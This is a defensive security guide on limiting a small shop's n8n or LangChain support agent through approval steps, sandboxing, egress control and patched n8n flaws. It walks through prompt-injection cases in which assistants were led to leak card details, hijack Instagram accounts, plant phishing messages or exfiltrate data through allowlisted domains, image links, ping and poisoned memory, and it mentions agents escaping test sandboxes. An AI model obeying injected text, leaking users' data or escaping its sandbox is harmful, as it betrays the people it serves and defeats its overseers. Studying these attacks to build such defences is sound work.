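Hand-written rules can be wrong too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* calls the manual work behind Progent's policies error-prone and warns that hostile text in a tool's result could cause Progent to loosen its limits during an update. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but a user can still approve the change.

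Zhu and colleagues asked several models to choose the smallest set of permission scopes for a given plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open-weight models in 20% to 34%. The stronger models usually chose enough permissions to finish the task, but often included some it didn't need. Human developers also request unnecessary permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when its advertised tools needed 32.

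Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output covers even drafts written before the agent runs, which seems stricter than a small shop needs. A model can reasonably draft the refund rule from the builder's own description, with no customer text in its context, if the builder then reads and tests the rule and prevents the model from changing it afterwards.

Someone also needs to be responsible for the rules. Millstone and colleagues give the person responsible for the data the power to set an upper limit, which the agent's builder can lower but not raise. In the shop, whoever runs the accounts could set the refund cap, and the builder could then choose a lower one for a new agent.

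### Which calls should wait for a person

Approval is most useful when an action is hard to undo, expensive if wrong, and dependent on information that isn't in the database. A large refund for a cracked teapot meets all three conditions. Looking up the sender's own orders meets none, so there is little reason to have a person approve each look-up. Replies are less clear-cut because an email can't be recalled, but the reply in this example goes only to the customer and contains only her own data. A shop might review every reply for the first few weeks and then only a sample.

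The model's confidence score should not determine which actions a person reviews, because a manipulated model may well have a high score. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of the score.

According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, the builder adds a review step between the agent and the chosen tools. When the model calls one of these tools, the workflow pauses and sends a request to a reviewer through n8n's own chat, Slack, Discord, Telegram, Microsoft Teams, Gmail, Outlook, WhatsApp or Google Chat. Sarvia's template in *Production AI Playbook* shows the basic arrangement, in which the agent must ask in the chat before it sends a contract but runs harmless tools without asking.

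Asking for approval in the same chat works when the user is the person who should give it. In a customer-facing chat, it would let customers approve their own refunds. n8n can send the request to a different channel, and the support agent's requests should go to one that only staff can use.

The builder writes the message that the reviewer sees and can insert `$tool.name`, the tool the model is trying to call, and `$tool.parameters`, the inputs for that call, including any fields the model fills in through `$fromAI()`. For a refund, these inputs might be just an order number and an amount, which aren't enough to judge a claim. The workflow should add the customer, the price, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the photo, taken from the shop's records and the email. A summary by the model is a poor substitute because an attacker who controls the model can also decide what the summary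 says.

If the reviewer approves, n8n runs the tool with those inputs. If she refuses, n8n cancels the action and informs the model. n8n advises builders to explain in the system prompt how the agent should respond to a refusal, such as by informing the user or suggesting an alternative. This helps when the model is working as intended, but a manipulated model may request the refund again, so the refund workflow should record the refusal and reject further refund calls for the same email.

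n8n's page describes review for whole tools, not for amounts above a threshold. To apply the cap, the builder could attach two refund tools. One enforces the 50-euro and three-a-day limits and runs unattended, while the other always waits for a person. A manipulated model can choose either without getting around the rule.

LangChain's `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`, which the builder has to add, pauses the run before selected tools and saves its state. A reviewer can then approve, edit or reject the call. In Zapier's ordinary workflows, the builder can put the refund after a Human in the Loop step, which holds the agent's proposal until someone responds.

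### Approving the exact call

A reviewer's approval protects the shop only if the call that runs is the one she saw. Suppose she approves a refund of 62 euros on order 1047, but the software only tells the model "approved" and has it write the call again. The new call could refund 620 euros or name a different order. The software must instead store the original call, show the reviewer the stored values and run exactly those. If she edits the amount, the policy check examines the edited call.

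Millstone and colleagues also require approval to cover every part of the held call that matters to the rules, and to arrive through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. An unanswered request should count as a refusal when it expires. They did not test long-lasting approvals, so these are design requirements rather than measured results.

The facts can also change while a call waits for approval. A colleague might refund the order by hand, and the reviewer might then approve the agent's earlier request. The workflow should check for previous refunds again after approval, immediately before payment. The reviewer can lift the 50-euro limit, but total refunds should still not exceed what the customer paid.

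### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests may stop reading them. Evoke Security and Meta raise this concern, and Zhu and colleagues say asking about every call often leads to decision fatigue. There are few direct measurements for agents. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use for several kinds of user and found that MiniScope would need confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests. One simulated user had to confirm a quarter as often as they would have if every operation needed approval. The simulation estimated how often an agent might interrupt someone, but it didn't test whether a real person would still be paying attention.

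The Progent experiments give some idea of how much careless approval weakens protection. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first set of rules stayed fixed. With rule updates switched on, the rate was 1.0% when every request was approved automatically and zero with careful human review. The reviewer was idealised and never granted a dangerous permission, so zero is a best case. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and keeping requests rare is probably more useful in practice than hoping that a reviewer stays alert.

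The shop can estimate how much time approvals would take. If it receives 200 emails a day, and the agent makes two look-ups and sends one reply for each, then adding 12 refunds brings the total to 612 calls. At 20 seconds each, approving them all would take about three hours and 24 minutes a day, and nearly all of the requests would be harmless. Under the cap, at least nine refunds need approval, which leaves time to look at the photos. Raising the daily limit from three refunds to ten could reduce the number needing approval to two, but the most the shop could lose through unapproved refunds would rise from 150 to 500 euros a day.

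## Isolating the code the agent runs

The refund cap protects the shop only if nobody can bypass the code that enforces it. On a self-hosted n8n server, that code shares a machine with the stored payment key and any other code the workflows run. If malicious code on that machine can read the key, it can contact the payment provider directly and bypass the cap.

The support agent has no tool that lets the model write programs, but it still depends on code. The builder may have written the refund rule in a Code node, n8n's step for JavaScript or Python. Many fields in the workflow contain expressions, short pieces of JavaScript that n8n evaluates during a run. The shop may also shrink customers' photos of broken teapots, and a specially made image can exploit a bug in the program that opens it. An agent that writes and runs its own code is riskier because a prompt injection can influence what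 that code does.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's AI Red Team of security testers published in January 2026, recommends that the operating system enforce the limits on what an agent's code can do. Software around an agent can inspect a tool call before it starts, but it can't monitor what a program launched by that call does next, so an attacker can use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. The operating system controls every process in the sandbox, however the process started.

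### What an escape would yield

Sandboxes fail, and in 2026 capable AI agents got out of test environments meant to contain them. It therefore makes sense to compare types of isolation by what the code could reach after an escape. That depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, processes and the network. Ordinary containers have their own view of all three but share the machine's kernel.

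| Isolation | What an escape yields | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered interpreter in the same process | Everything the main program can reach, including its secrets | Very little |
| Child process under the same user | The files and secrets that user can read, usually including the main program's | A little memory |
| Separate container | The container's contents, or the whole machine if the kernel also has a flaw | A second image to run and update |
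| Container with its own user-space kernel, such as gVisor | A restricted process on the machine, from which the attacker needs another flaw | Slower file and network access, and some incompatible programs |
| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The machine, if the virtualisation software has a flaw | More memory, and a server that supports virtualisation |

gVisor, which Google developed, is an ordinary program that answers most of the code's requests to the kernel, so the code rarely touches the real one. A microVM gives the code a complete kernel of its own.

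How the administrator sets up the isolation can matter as much as its type. Activepieces, another automation platform that companies can host themselves, documents two ways to run a workflow's code. One uses a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. The other creates a new set of Linux namespaces for each run, which separate processes and files as a container does. Creating the namespaces requires a container with administrator-like privileges, so malicious code may be able to reach the kernel. Activepieces recommends the V8 isolate for companies and uses it in its own cloud service.

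The support agent can reasonably shrink photos in a separate container. If the shop let the model write programs after reading strangers' emails, a microVM would be worth the extra work.

### Where n8n runs code

n8n handles expressions and Code nodes separately, and a builder who has isolated one has not isolated the other.

n8n evaluates expressions in its own process. Its older engine, `legacy`, filters them but provides no isolation, according to n8n's *Expression engine*. Since version 2.35.0, released in August 2026, the default has been `vm`, which uses a V8 isolate. On the 1.x line, the default changed in 1.123.73. The new engine also stops any expression that runs for more than five seconds or needs more than 128 MiB of memory. An administrator who once set the engine to `legacy` has to change it by hand.

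The isolate is an improvement, but it runs inside the n8n process. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes a flaw in the `vm` engine that let a user with permission to edit workflows disrupt the main process and make n8n unavailable.

The n8n editor also evaluates expressions in the builder's browser to preview their results, and it still uses the `legacy` engine by default. One user can therefore save an expression that runs in a colleague's browser. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, which n8n fixed in versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2. Since version 2.41.0, administrators can switch the editor to a sandboxed engine called `quickjs`, which n8n strongly recommends.

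n8n runs the code from Code nodes in a separate process called a task runner. The node sends its task to a broker inside n8n, an available runner picks it up, and the result comes back through the broker. The runner's mode determines what the code could reach if it escaped.

In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same user account as n8n. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this "insecure by design". It warns that anyone who can edit a workflow could read the database, the stored credentials, the environment variables and the key that encrypts the credentials. In external mode, the runner runs in a separate container next to n8n. n8n recommends external mode for production and for any instance with sensitive data, and accepts internal mode only on isolated instances with trusted or mock data.

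Version 2.0 of n8n, which reached its stable release in December 2025, turned task runners on by default. On 1.x, Code nodes run inside the main process without isolation unless an administrator turns task runners on. Version 2.0 also blocked Code nodes from reading environment variables and restricted n8n's file nodes to one directory. In its announcement, n8n said that all Code nodes would now run in isolated environments. This overstated the isolation for most Code nodes, because the default was internal mode, which n8n now calls insecure. Python Code nodes, however, have required external mode since 2.0.

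Version 3.0 deprecates internal mode but doesn't remove it. n8n logs a warning at startup even if the administrator never chose a mode, so internal mode is evidently still the default. Version 3.0 also cuts the time limit for a Code node from five minutes to one and requires self-hosted installations to run in Docker, a system for running containers. Once an installation runs in Docker, adding a runner container takes less work.

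n8n first released 3.0 on 27 October 2026. In late November, n8n still listed 2.49.8 as the stable version, so version 3 left early access in practice only around the start of December.

In external mode, the runner's version must match n8n's, and the two containers need a shared secret to connect. If the shop spreads its workflows over several n8n worker processes, each worker needs its own runner container. With n8n's example settings, an idle runner shuts down after 15 seconds, so the next task must wait for it to start again.

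The administrator can restrict the runner's container further. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends an image without a shell or package manager, an unprivileged user account, a filesystem that is read-only except for a small temporary folder, and a rule that stops code from reading the Linux files that reveal environment variables. The page describes external runners as "fully isolated", which overstates what a container does, because the runner still shares the machine's kernel. The recommendations also don't include a limit on the runner's network access.

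n8n's runner image also blocks extra code packages until the administrator allows them. Allowing a package that can start other programs leaves the container as the only real barrier.

n8n's own assistant, which writes and tests workflows for builders, runs its code in another sandbox, away from the n8n server. n8n considers its bundled version suitable for local development and recommends a managed service, Daytona, for production. That sandbox covers the code the assistant runs while building. Once the builder publishes a workflow, its Code nodes use the task runner like any others.

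### Seven escapes in eight months

Public records from December 2025 to August 2026 described at least seven ways to escape n8n's isolation, five through expressions and two through task runners.

Researchers kept finding new expression flaws after each repair. GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) describes the earliest of the five, which affected versions as far back as 0.211.0 and let a logged-in user run code with all the privileges of the n8n process. The security company JFrog reported another in January, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026), and Fidelis Security describes a third. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) covers further escapes that n8n fixed in February. In July, the company Security Joes tested the February repair and found another escape, The Hacker News (2026) reported. It relied on two weaknesses that n8n's tests did not cover, according to Security Joes.

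Of the two runner flaws, one affected Python code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), and the other affected JavaScript, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026).

The scores below run from 0 to 10. Raters use different versions of the scale, which is partly why CVE-2026-27577 has two scores, one from n8n's GitHub advisory and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

| Flaw | Published | Component | Severity and rater | Fixed in | Internal runner | External runner |
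|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | 19 December 2025 | Expressions | Critical (n8n) | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | Code runs as n8n | The same |
| CVE-2026-1470 | 27 January 2026 | Expressions | 9.9 (JFrog) | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 | Code runs as n8n | The same |
| CVE-2026-25049 | February 2026 | Expressions | 9.4 (Fidelis Security) | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 | Full control of the server | The same |
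| CVE-2026-27577 | 25 February 2026 | Expressions | 9.4 (n8n), 9.9 (NVD) | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | Commands run on the server | The same |
| CVE-2026-72765 | 11 August 2026 | Expressions | 8.7 (n8n) | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 | Commands run as n8n | The same |
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 January 2026 | Python runner | 9.9 (OSV) | Releases after 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2 | Takeover of n8n | Code stays in the runner's container |
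| CVE-2026-27495 | 25 February 2026 | JavaScript runner | Critical (n8n) | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | Takeover of the server | Possible access to other tasks on the runner |

n8n released its fix for CVE-2026-72765 on 22 July, about three weeks before the flaw received its number. Its advisory lists no repaired 1.x version.

An attacker who takes over the n8n process can get more than the support agent's credentials. Security Joes told The Hacker News that its escape could expose the encryption key and, with it, every credential stored in n8n. It could also open a route to databases and internal services. The company had seen no attacks using the flaw. The Hacker News compared n8n's code before and after the fix and confirmed one of the two weaknesses, but not the whole chain.

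The table is incomplete. In September, for example, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) recorded another flaw in the `legacy` engine. n8n had fixed all five expression flaws in the table before it made the isolate the default, so they provide little evidence of how well the new engine will resist attacks.

### An external runner doesn't contain an expression flaw

A task runner executes only the code in Code nodes. Expressions run in the n8n process, which can read the credentials and the encryption key. Moving the runner to a hardened container therefore gave no more protection against the five expression flaws than leaving everything on the default settings.

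External mode greatly reduced the impact of the two runner flaws. An attacker using the Python flaw could take over an internal-mode instance, but in external mode got only the runner's container, which need not hold any credentials. Some risk remains in external mode, as the JavaScript flaw illustrates. If several workflows share a runner, an escape from one may reach another's data, such as the customer orders that the refund rule checks. A company that lets many people write Code nodes can keep the support agent on a separate n8n instance.

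To limit the damage from an expression flaw, the administrator has to restrict n8n itself by running it in its own container under an unprivileged user, limiting its network access, and storing only the credentials its workflows need. Letting fewer people edit workflows also helps, but n8n describes this as an incomplete, short-term measure, and installing the fixed version matters more.

### Whether an email can trigger these flaws

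All seven flaws in the table require an account on the n8n instance, and most require one that can edit workflows. A colleague or someone with a colleague's login could exploit them, but someone writing to the support address couldn't do so directly. When an expression reads an email, n8n inserts the text as data and doesn't run it as code, even if it looks like an expression.

Injected text can do more if the agent can edit workflows. n8n has a node that controls n8n through its own API, and a builder could attach it to an agent as a tool. An attacker who manipulated the model could then have it write a malicious expression into a workflow. Version 3.0 also gave the node an operation that adds a user to a project, with a role as high as admin, but a support agent doesn't need to edit workflows or add users.

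The other danger is a field that evaluates the text it receives. n8n's `$evaluateExpression()` function runs text as an expression. Version 3.0 removes the function from the Code node, where it had already stopped working under default settings, but n8n notes that it still works in expression fields. Passing it text from an email or the model is never safe.

n8n has made this mistake in its own code. CVE-2026-27493, which it fixed in the February 2026 releases, affected certain workflows with public forms. n8n could evaluate a visitor's answer as an expression, so a stranger with no account could combine this with one of the expression escapes and run commands on the server. No model had to be involved.

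CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* describes a flaw in `$fromAI()`, the function that lets the model fill in a tool's inputs. The flaw allowed code to run in the main n8n process, but the attacker had to control the name the builder gives the input, not the value the model supplies, so exploiting it also required permission to build workflows. The fixed versions include 2.35.4 and 2.36.2, so some releases with the new default engine still had the flaw.

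CVE-2026-21858 is an exception because exploiting it didn't require an account. It let an attacker read files on the n8n server through some workflows with public forms, and those files could contain enough information to take over the instance. n8n fixed it in version 1.121.0. An email-triggered support agent doesn't expose this route, but a contact form on the same instance could. The attack bypassed the model, so neither a careful system prompt nor a short tool list would have helped.

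### Moving LangChain tools out of the host program

CVE-2025-68664 was a flaw in how LangChain saves its objects as text and loads them later. When saving, LangChain failed to mark some outside data as plain data. When loading, it could mistake that data for one of its own objects and, under the default settings of the time, fill in secrets from the program's environment variables. The affected data included parts of a model's response, so an attacker could reach the flaw through prompt injection, without an account. LangChain fixed it in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of its core package.

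This flaw was serious partly because a LangChain tool normally runs inside the same program as the agent and shares its files, environment variables and network connections. If a developer adds a tool that runs Python code, the code the model writes has the same access unless the developer arranges to run it elsewhere, which LangChain leaves to them.

One way is to run the whole agent in a sandbox, including its program, its tools and any code they start. This also limits the damage from a flaw in LangChain itself. But the program needs the model provider's API key and the credentials its tools use, so these secrets are in the same sandbox as the code the model writes. Malicious code could steal them without escaping the sandbox.

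The alternative is to run the agent outside the sandbox and give it the sandbox as a tool. The agent sends code over the network, and the sandbox runs it and returns the result. The credentials stay in the agent's program, and the sandbox gets only the files that the job requires. However, LangChain and every other tool still run in the agent's program. The result may also contain an injection if the code has processed untrusted content.

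| | Where the secrets are | What malicious code in the sandbox can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent in a sandbox | Inside, with the code | The agent's credentials and everything they permit |
| Sandbox as a tool | Outside, in the agent's program | The files sent for the job and any network access the sandbox has |

For a LangChain support agent that shrinks photos, using a sandbox as a tool is the better choice, because an image that exploits the photo program can't reach the payment key. The builder can also run the agent's own program in a separate container, which limits the damage from a flaw in LangChain and still keeps the credentials away from the photo program.

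Zapier runs the JavaScript or Python in a code step on servers it manages, with limits on running time and memory, and its customers can't choose how the code is isolated. The builder decides which fields from earlier steps the code receives, so a step that formats a delivery date can be given the date without the customer's address. Code steps can make web requests, so malicious code could send out any field it receives. Enterprise administrators can block these requests for an agent's code actions, but Zapier's customers otherwise have to trust its isolation.

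### What runs outside the isolation

A task runner isolates only part of an n8n workflow. n8n's built-in nodes, including the one that edits images, and community nodes run in the main process or in a worker process that has the same access to credentials.

A community node is a software package that runs with n8n's own privileges on the machine. Its code can read the data that passes through it, and it may be able to read the server's files, environment variables and stored credentials. An external runner doesn't change this. n8n reviews some of these packages and marks them as verified, which lowers the risk but doesn't restrict what the code can do when it runs. An administrator who switches unverified nodes back on in version 3.0 gives up one of the more useful protections in the upgrade.

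If the shop uses an unverified node to check a parcel's status, the builder can often replace it with an HTTP Request node that has a fixed address. Otherwise, the builder can run the unverified node on a second n8n instance that has no customer data or payment keys.

Programs built with LangChain have similar gaps. NVIDIA warns that hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. If an agent can write to the file that defines these commands, it can later have its own code run outside the sandbox, even if the sandbox is working correctly.

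### Controlling where code can connect

An egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. It can prevent code from sending stolen data out, even if the code has full control of its container. NVIDIA includes egress controls among its required measures because they also stop an attacker from opening a remote connection into the machine.

n8n's runner is easy to restrict. It needs to reach the task broker inside n8n, which supplies the data and takes back the result. If the builder's code uses no outside services, the administrator can block all other connections from the runner's container.

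n8n itself needs more. For the support agent, it has to reach the customer database, Gmail, the payment provider and the model provider. The administrator can route its traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards network requests, and allow only those destinations. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which servers may translate domain names into addresses, because malicious code can hide data in the names it looks up.

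A domain allowlist can't distinguish two accounts at the same service. If the proxy allows Gmail, an attacker who controls the n8n process could send customer data to his own Gmail account. This is still harder than sending it to any server on the internet, and it leaves the attacker's account in Google's records.

n8n has a setting of its own for a related problem. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that he can't reach himself. One common target is the metadata service of a cloud provider, which may hand out temporary credentials to any program on the machine. An agent with a free HTTP tool could be manipulated into making such a request.

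n8n's SSRF protection is off until an administrator sets `N8N_SSRF_PROTECTION_ENABLED` to true. n8n then refuses requests to the server itself, private networks and the cloud metadata address. Version 3.0 blocks four more ranges, including two IPv6 ranges that can disguise an ordinary internal address. An administrator can permit an internal service by name or address. n8n advises keeping the keyword `default` in the list of blocked ranges, because replacing it with specific ranges means re-entering the whole built-in list.

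This setting doesn't prevent data theft, since it allows connections to every public address. It also runs inside n8n, so an attacker who has taken over the n8n process can bypass it. A firewall or proxy outside the container would still apply.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Some code needs a key to use an outside service. A photo tool, for example, might send images to a paid service that removes backgrounds. If the builder puts the key in an environment variable, any code in the sandbox can read it and send it elsewhere.

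NVIDIA recommends secret injection instead. In one common arrangement, the code sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox without including the real key. The proxy checks the destination, adds the key, and forwards the request. Malicious code can still use the photo service while the sandbox is running, but it can't take the key elsewhere or keep using it after the administrator shuts down the sandbox.

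If the key permits harmful operations, the proxy has to check more than the destination. A proxy that adds the payment key to every request to the payment provider would let malicious code issue refunds as if it had the key. The small refund program suggested earlier avoids this by accepting only one operation and applying the cap itself. The proxy must also refuse to add keys to requests to unknown addresses, for the same reason that n8n's credentials have a domain allowlist.

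### NVIDIA's controls applied to the shop

NVIDIA requires three controls and recommends six more. The advice comes from the red team's experience and not from a controlled test, and it mainly concerns coding agents on developers' computers. Most of it carries over to the shop:

| Control | Status | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Required | The runner can contact only n8n's broker |
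| Block writing files outside the working folder | Required | The runner can write only to a temporary folder |
| Block all changes to the agent's configuration | Required | The agent can't edit workflows, tool lists or rules |
| Block reading files outside the working folder | Recommended | The runner's container holds no keys or customer files |
| Sandbox the whole program and everything it starts, under its own user where possible | Recommended | n8n has a restricted container too, not just the runner |
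| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the machine's | Recommended | Code that the model writes runs in a microVM |
| Ask a person about every exception, every time | Recommended | Approval for one connection doesn't permit the next |
| Inject secrets from outside | Recommended | A proxy adds the key for the photo service |
| Clear out sandboxes regularly | Recommended | The shop deletes photos and temporary files after each job |

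NVIDIA is strictest about configuration files. It says the agent should be unable to change them even with a user's approval, and a person should make any change by hand. For other actions, it suggests that administrators first block access to critical files in a way that no user can override. The agent may then work freely in its own folder and perform a short list of specific operations outside it. Anything else needs approval. An agent that answers email at night has nobody to ask, so the shop should block those actions instead.

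A small shop doesn't need all nine controls on the first day. It can start by moving the runner to its own container and cutting off that container's network access, which takes a few lines of configuration and would have limited both runner flaws. Restricting n8n's own connections takes longer because the administrator has to find out what every workflow uses. Together with a restricted container for n8n and a short list of stored credentials, that restriction limits what an attacker can do after escaping through an expression. The shop can add the microVM when it wants an agent that writes code.

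## What a manipulated agent can still do inside an intact sandbox

Suppose the shop has all of NVIDIA's controls in place and no code escapes the sandbox. A manipulated agent can still email one customer's order history to a stranger if its email tool allows any recipient. The sandbox confines code, but the agent sends email through a connector (the platform's ready-made link to an outside service), which doesn't require the model to write any code.

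When the model requests an email, n8n's main process attaches the stored mail credential and contacts Gmail without involving the task runner, and Google delivers the message from its own servers. If the administrator has also put n8n in a restricted container, the request leaves it as a connection to Gmail, which the builder had to allow so that the agent could answer customers. The container's rules don't filter emails by content, so they allow an email containing a stolen order history just as they allow an apology.

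An update to a record works the same way. The change happens in a database or at an outside service, after a login with a valid credential. This is also true of changes made by LangChain tools that run in the agent's own program.

### Which limit addresses which harm

| Harm | Does a sandbox limit it? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the host's files | Yes | A container or microVM that holds only the files for the job |
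| Taking the platform's secrets | Yes, if they are outside the sandbox | A separate runner, with a proxy that adds any key the code needs |
| Reaching the internal network | Yes | Egress control outside the sandbox |
| Surviving a restart | Yes, for programs and files | A read-only filesystem and a fresh sandbox for each job |
| Misusing a granted tool | No | Inputs that the workflow fixes, policy checks, caps and approval |
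| Sending data to a permitted destination | No | A fixed recipient, and less private data in the context |
| Corrupting records | No | Read-only credentials, or a short list of fields that the tool may change |
| Misleading the user | Hardly | Facts that ordinary software takes from the records, and checks on links |

A "yes" in this table depends on how the administrator configures the sandbox. A container that can reach every address on the internal network does not protect that network, however well it isolates files.

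### Using a granted tool for the wrong purpose

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, shows how much damage ordinary actions can do. Tenable's researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents without programming. The agent let customers book a trip and view or change a booking by creating, reading and updating items in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and lists. This was a demonstration with invented customers and card numbers.

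The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions. It refused to list its tools when they first asked, but listed them after they reworded the request. They had chosen an action that reads only one item, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking at a time. When they asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent ran the action repeatedly and returned the card details for all three. The permission that let customers change their travel dates also covered the price, so the researchers could then get the agent to cut a price from $1,000 to $0.

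Limiting each request to one booking would have been poor protection even if it had worked, since a stranger could still guess a booking number. The look-up should have taken the customer's identity from a login and left out the card details. The update action should have been able to change only certain fields, such as the dates and the number of guests. Tenable also recommends limits on fields and values, even if the builder has to split up the data to enforce them. It reports no fix by Microsoft. The gaps came from how the researchers set up the agent, so another builder could easily leave the same ones.

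Attackers exploited a similar gap on a large scale in 2026. In March, Meta had introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could help people recover access to their accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers asked it to link someone else's Instagram account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attackers used to reset the password. They briefly defaced the Obama White House account and claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* puts the total at 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May.

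This was a real attack, though it involved hardly any manipulation. The attackers simply asked the assistant for what they wanted. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that the assistant changed the address without verifying who was asking. The system lacked a check outside the model, such as a code sent to the address already on file. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Krebs on Security notes that even a text-message code would probably have stopped them.

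Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, according to All About Cookies, and said it had resolved the issue. But The Next Web reports that hijackings continued the next day. A security blog cited by Krebs on Security says nobody breached Meta's internal databases. The attackers didn't need to, because the assistant already had permission to change the accounts.

### Misleading the person who reads the answer

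An agent can do harm through what it writes even if it changes nothing. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a target €0.02 with a prompt injection in the transfer's description. When the target asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a phishing message inside the banking app.

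This was a proof of concept, but it was convincing because most people would trust a warning from their own bank's app more than one in an email. The assistant read only the transactions it was supposed to read and answered the person who had asked, so narrower permissions would not have helped much. Ordinary software can display the amounts and payees itself and remove links that lead outside the bank's site. But the model would still write the rest of the reply, and one false sentence may be enough to make someone call a fraudster.

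### Permitted destinations as exits

An egress allowlist protects much less once it includes a service where anyone can open an account, such as Gmail. Mail, chat and file-storage services all let users send messages or share files with other people, so an attacker can collect stolen data through their own account.

A permitted domain can also change owners. In 2025, the security company Noma used an expired domain to get data out of Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's account of the attack. Salesforce's customers can put a form on their websites for people interested in a product. Noma placed an injection in the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters, and Salesforce stored it with the other sales leads.

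Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to look at that lead and answer its questions. The agent read the injected text, looked up the email addresses of the company's leads, and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the email addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

Salesforce tried to prevent this with a list of sites from which the browser could load images. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The list also allowed every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage from Amazon, so recovering the expired domain may not have been enough to prevent the attack.

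Noma rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Its attack was a proof of concept, and its account mentions no theft from real companies. The agent could reach the sales database, which may hold contact details, sales plans and internal messages. An up-to-date list would have blocked the route Noma used to send data out. Giving the agent only the lead the employee asked about would have been a stronger limit, because the agent would then have had no other addresses to leak.

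Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Nudge Security dates the fix to 8 September, when Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce said the list would stop agents from calling or generating malicious links after an injection.

That fix covers web addresses but not email recipients. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Agentforce flaw, in which text in a public form made the agent email sales leads to an outsider. In a similar Copilot Studio flaw, CVE-2026-21520, text in a SharePoint form made the agent use its connected actions to send customer data to an attacker's mailbox. According to CSO Online (2026), the company Capsule Security found both flaws. Both attacks were demonstrations, and both vendors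 have released patches.

A patch doesn't always add the missing limit on what an agent can do. Researchers writing on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describe how they stole data through a Copilot Studio agent they had built. Microsoft released a fix within two months, but the researchers' tests suggest it was mainly a filter that recognises malicious prompts. Restricting the agent to a fixed recipient would have blocked the theft however the prompt was worded.

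Rules about links can also fail to stop data leaks. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opens, so that an injection couldn't make it attach private data to them. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware got around this by supplying a set of ready-made links, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. ChatGPT didn't alter the links, but its choice of which ones to open revealed the data. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025.

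Commands need the same scrutiny as websites. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an injection that used `ping` to leak keys by putting them in the domain names it looked up.

### Injected text that waits

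The injection in the ForcedLeak attack sat in a database until an employee asked about it. Stored text is dangerous because limits usually apply to one run, while the text can affect a later one. Restarting the sandbox removes malicious programs but leaves the stored text in place.

An agent's memory is an obvious place for an attacker to store malicious instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious document or website made ChatGPT's Mac app save instructions as a memory. The app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. OpenAI responded by checking the addresses ChatGPT connects to, which makes the theft harder but doesn't keep malicious instructions out of the memory. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest cleaning the text before the app saves it, or at least asking the user to confirm each memory.

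Radware's research on ChatGPT also included one instruction that stayed in memory and another that used the victim's inbox to spread to other people, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Poisoned memory was used again in July 2026, in one of four attacks that research teams revealed within ten days, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*.

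Injected text can do more harm if a different agent, with wider access, reads it later. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a developer's coding agent in the editor Cursor that read a malicious Jira ticket and leaked secrets from the developer's computer, which could include cloud credentials. The attacker needed no access to that computer, but the attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira tools or let the agent run everything automatically.

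The shop could create the same problem with two workflows that each look harmless. Suppose the support workflow copies every email into a spreadsheet. On Mondays, a second agent reads the new rows and writes a report for the manager. For this job, it has permission to search the whole customer database and send emails to anyone. An injection that arrives on Thursday achieves little at first, because the support agent can look up only the sender's own data. On Monday, the second agent reads the same text and could be tricked into emailing any customer's data to the attacker.

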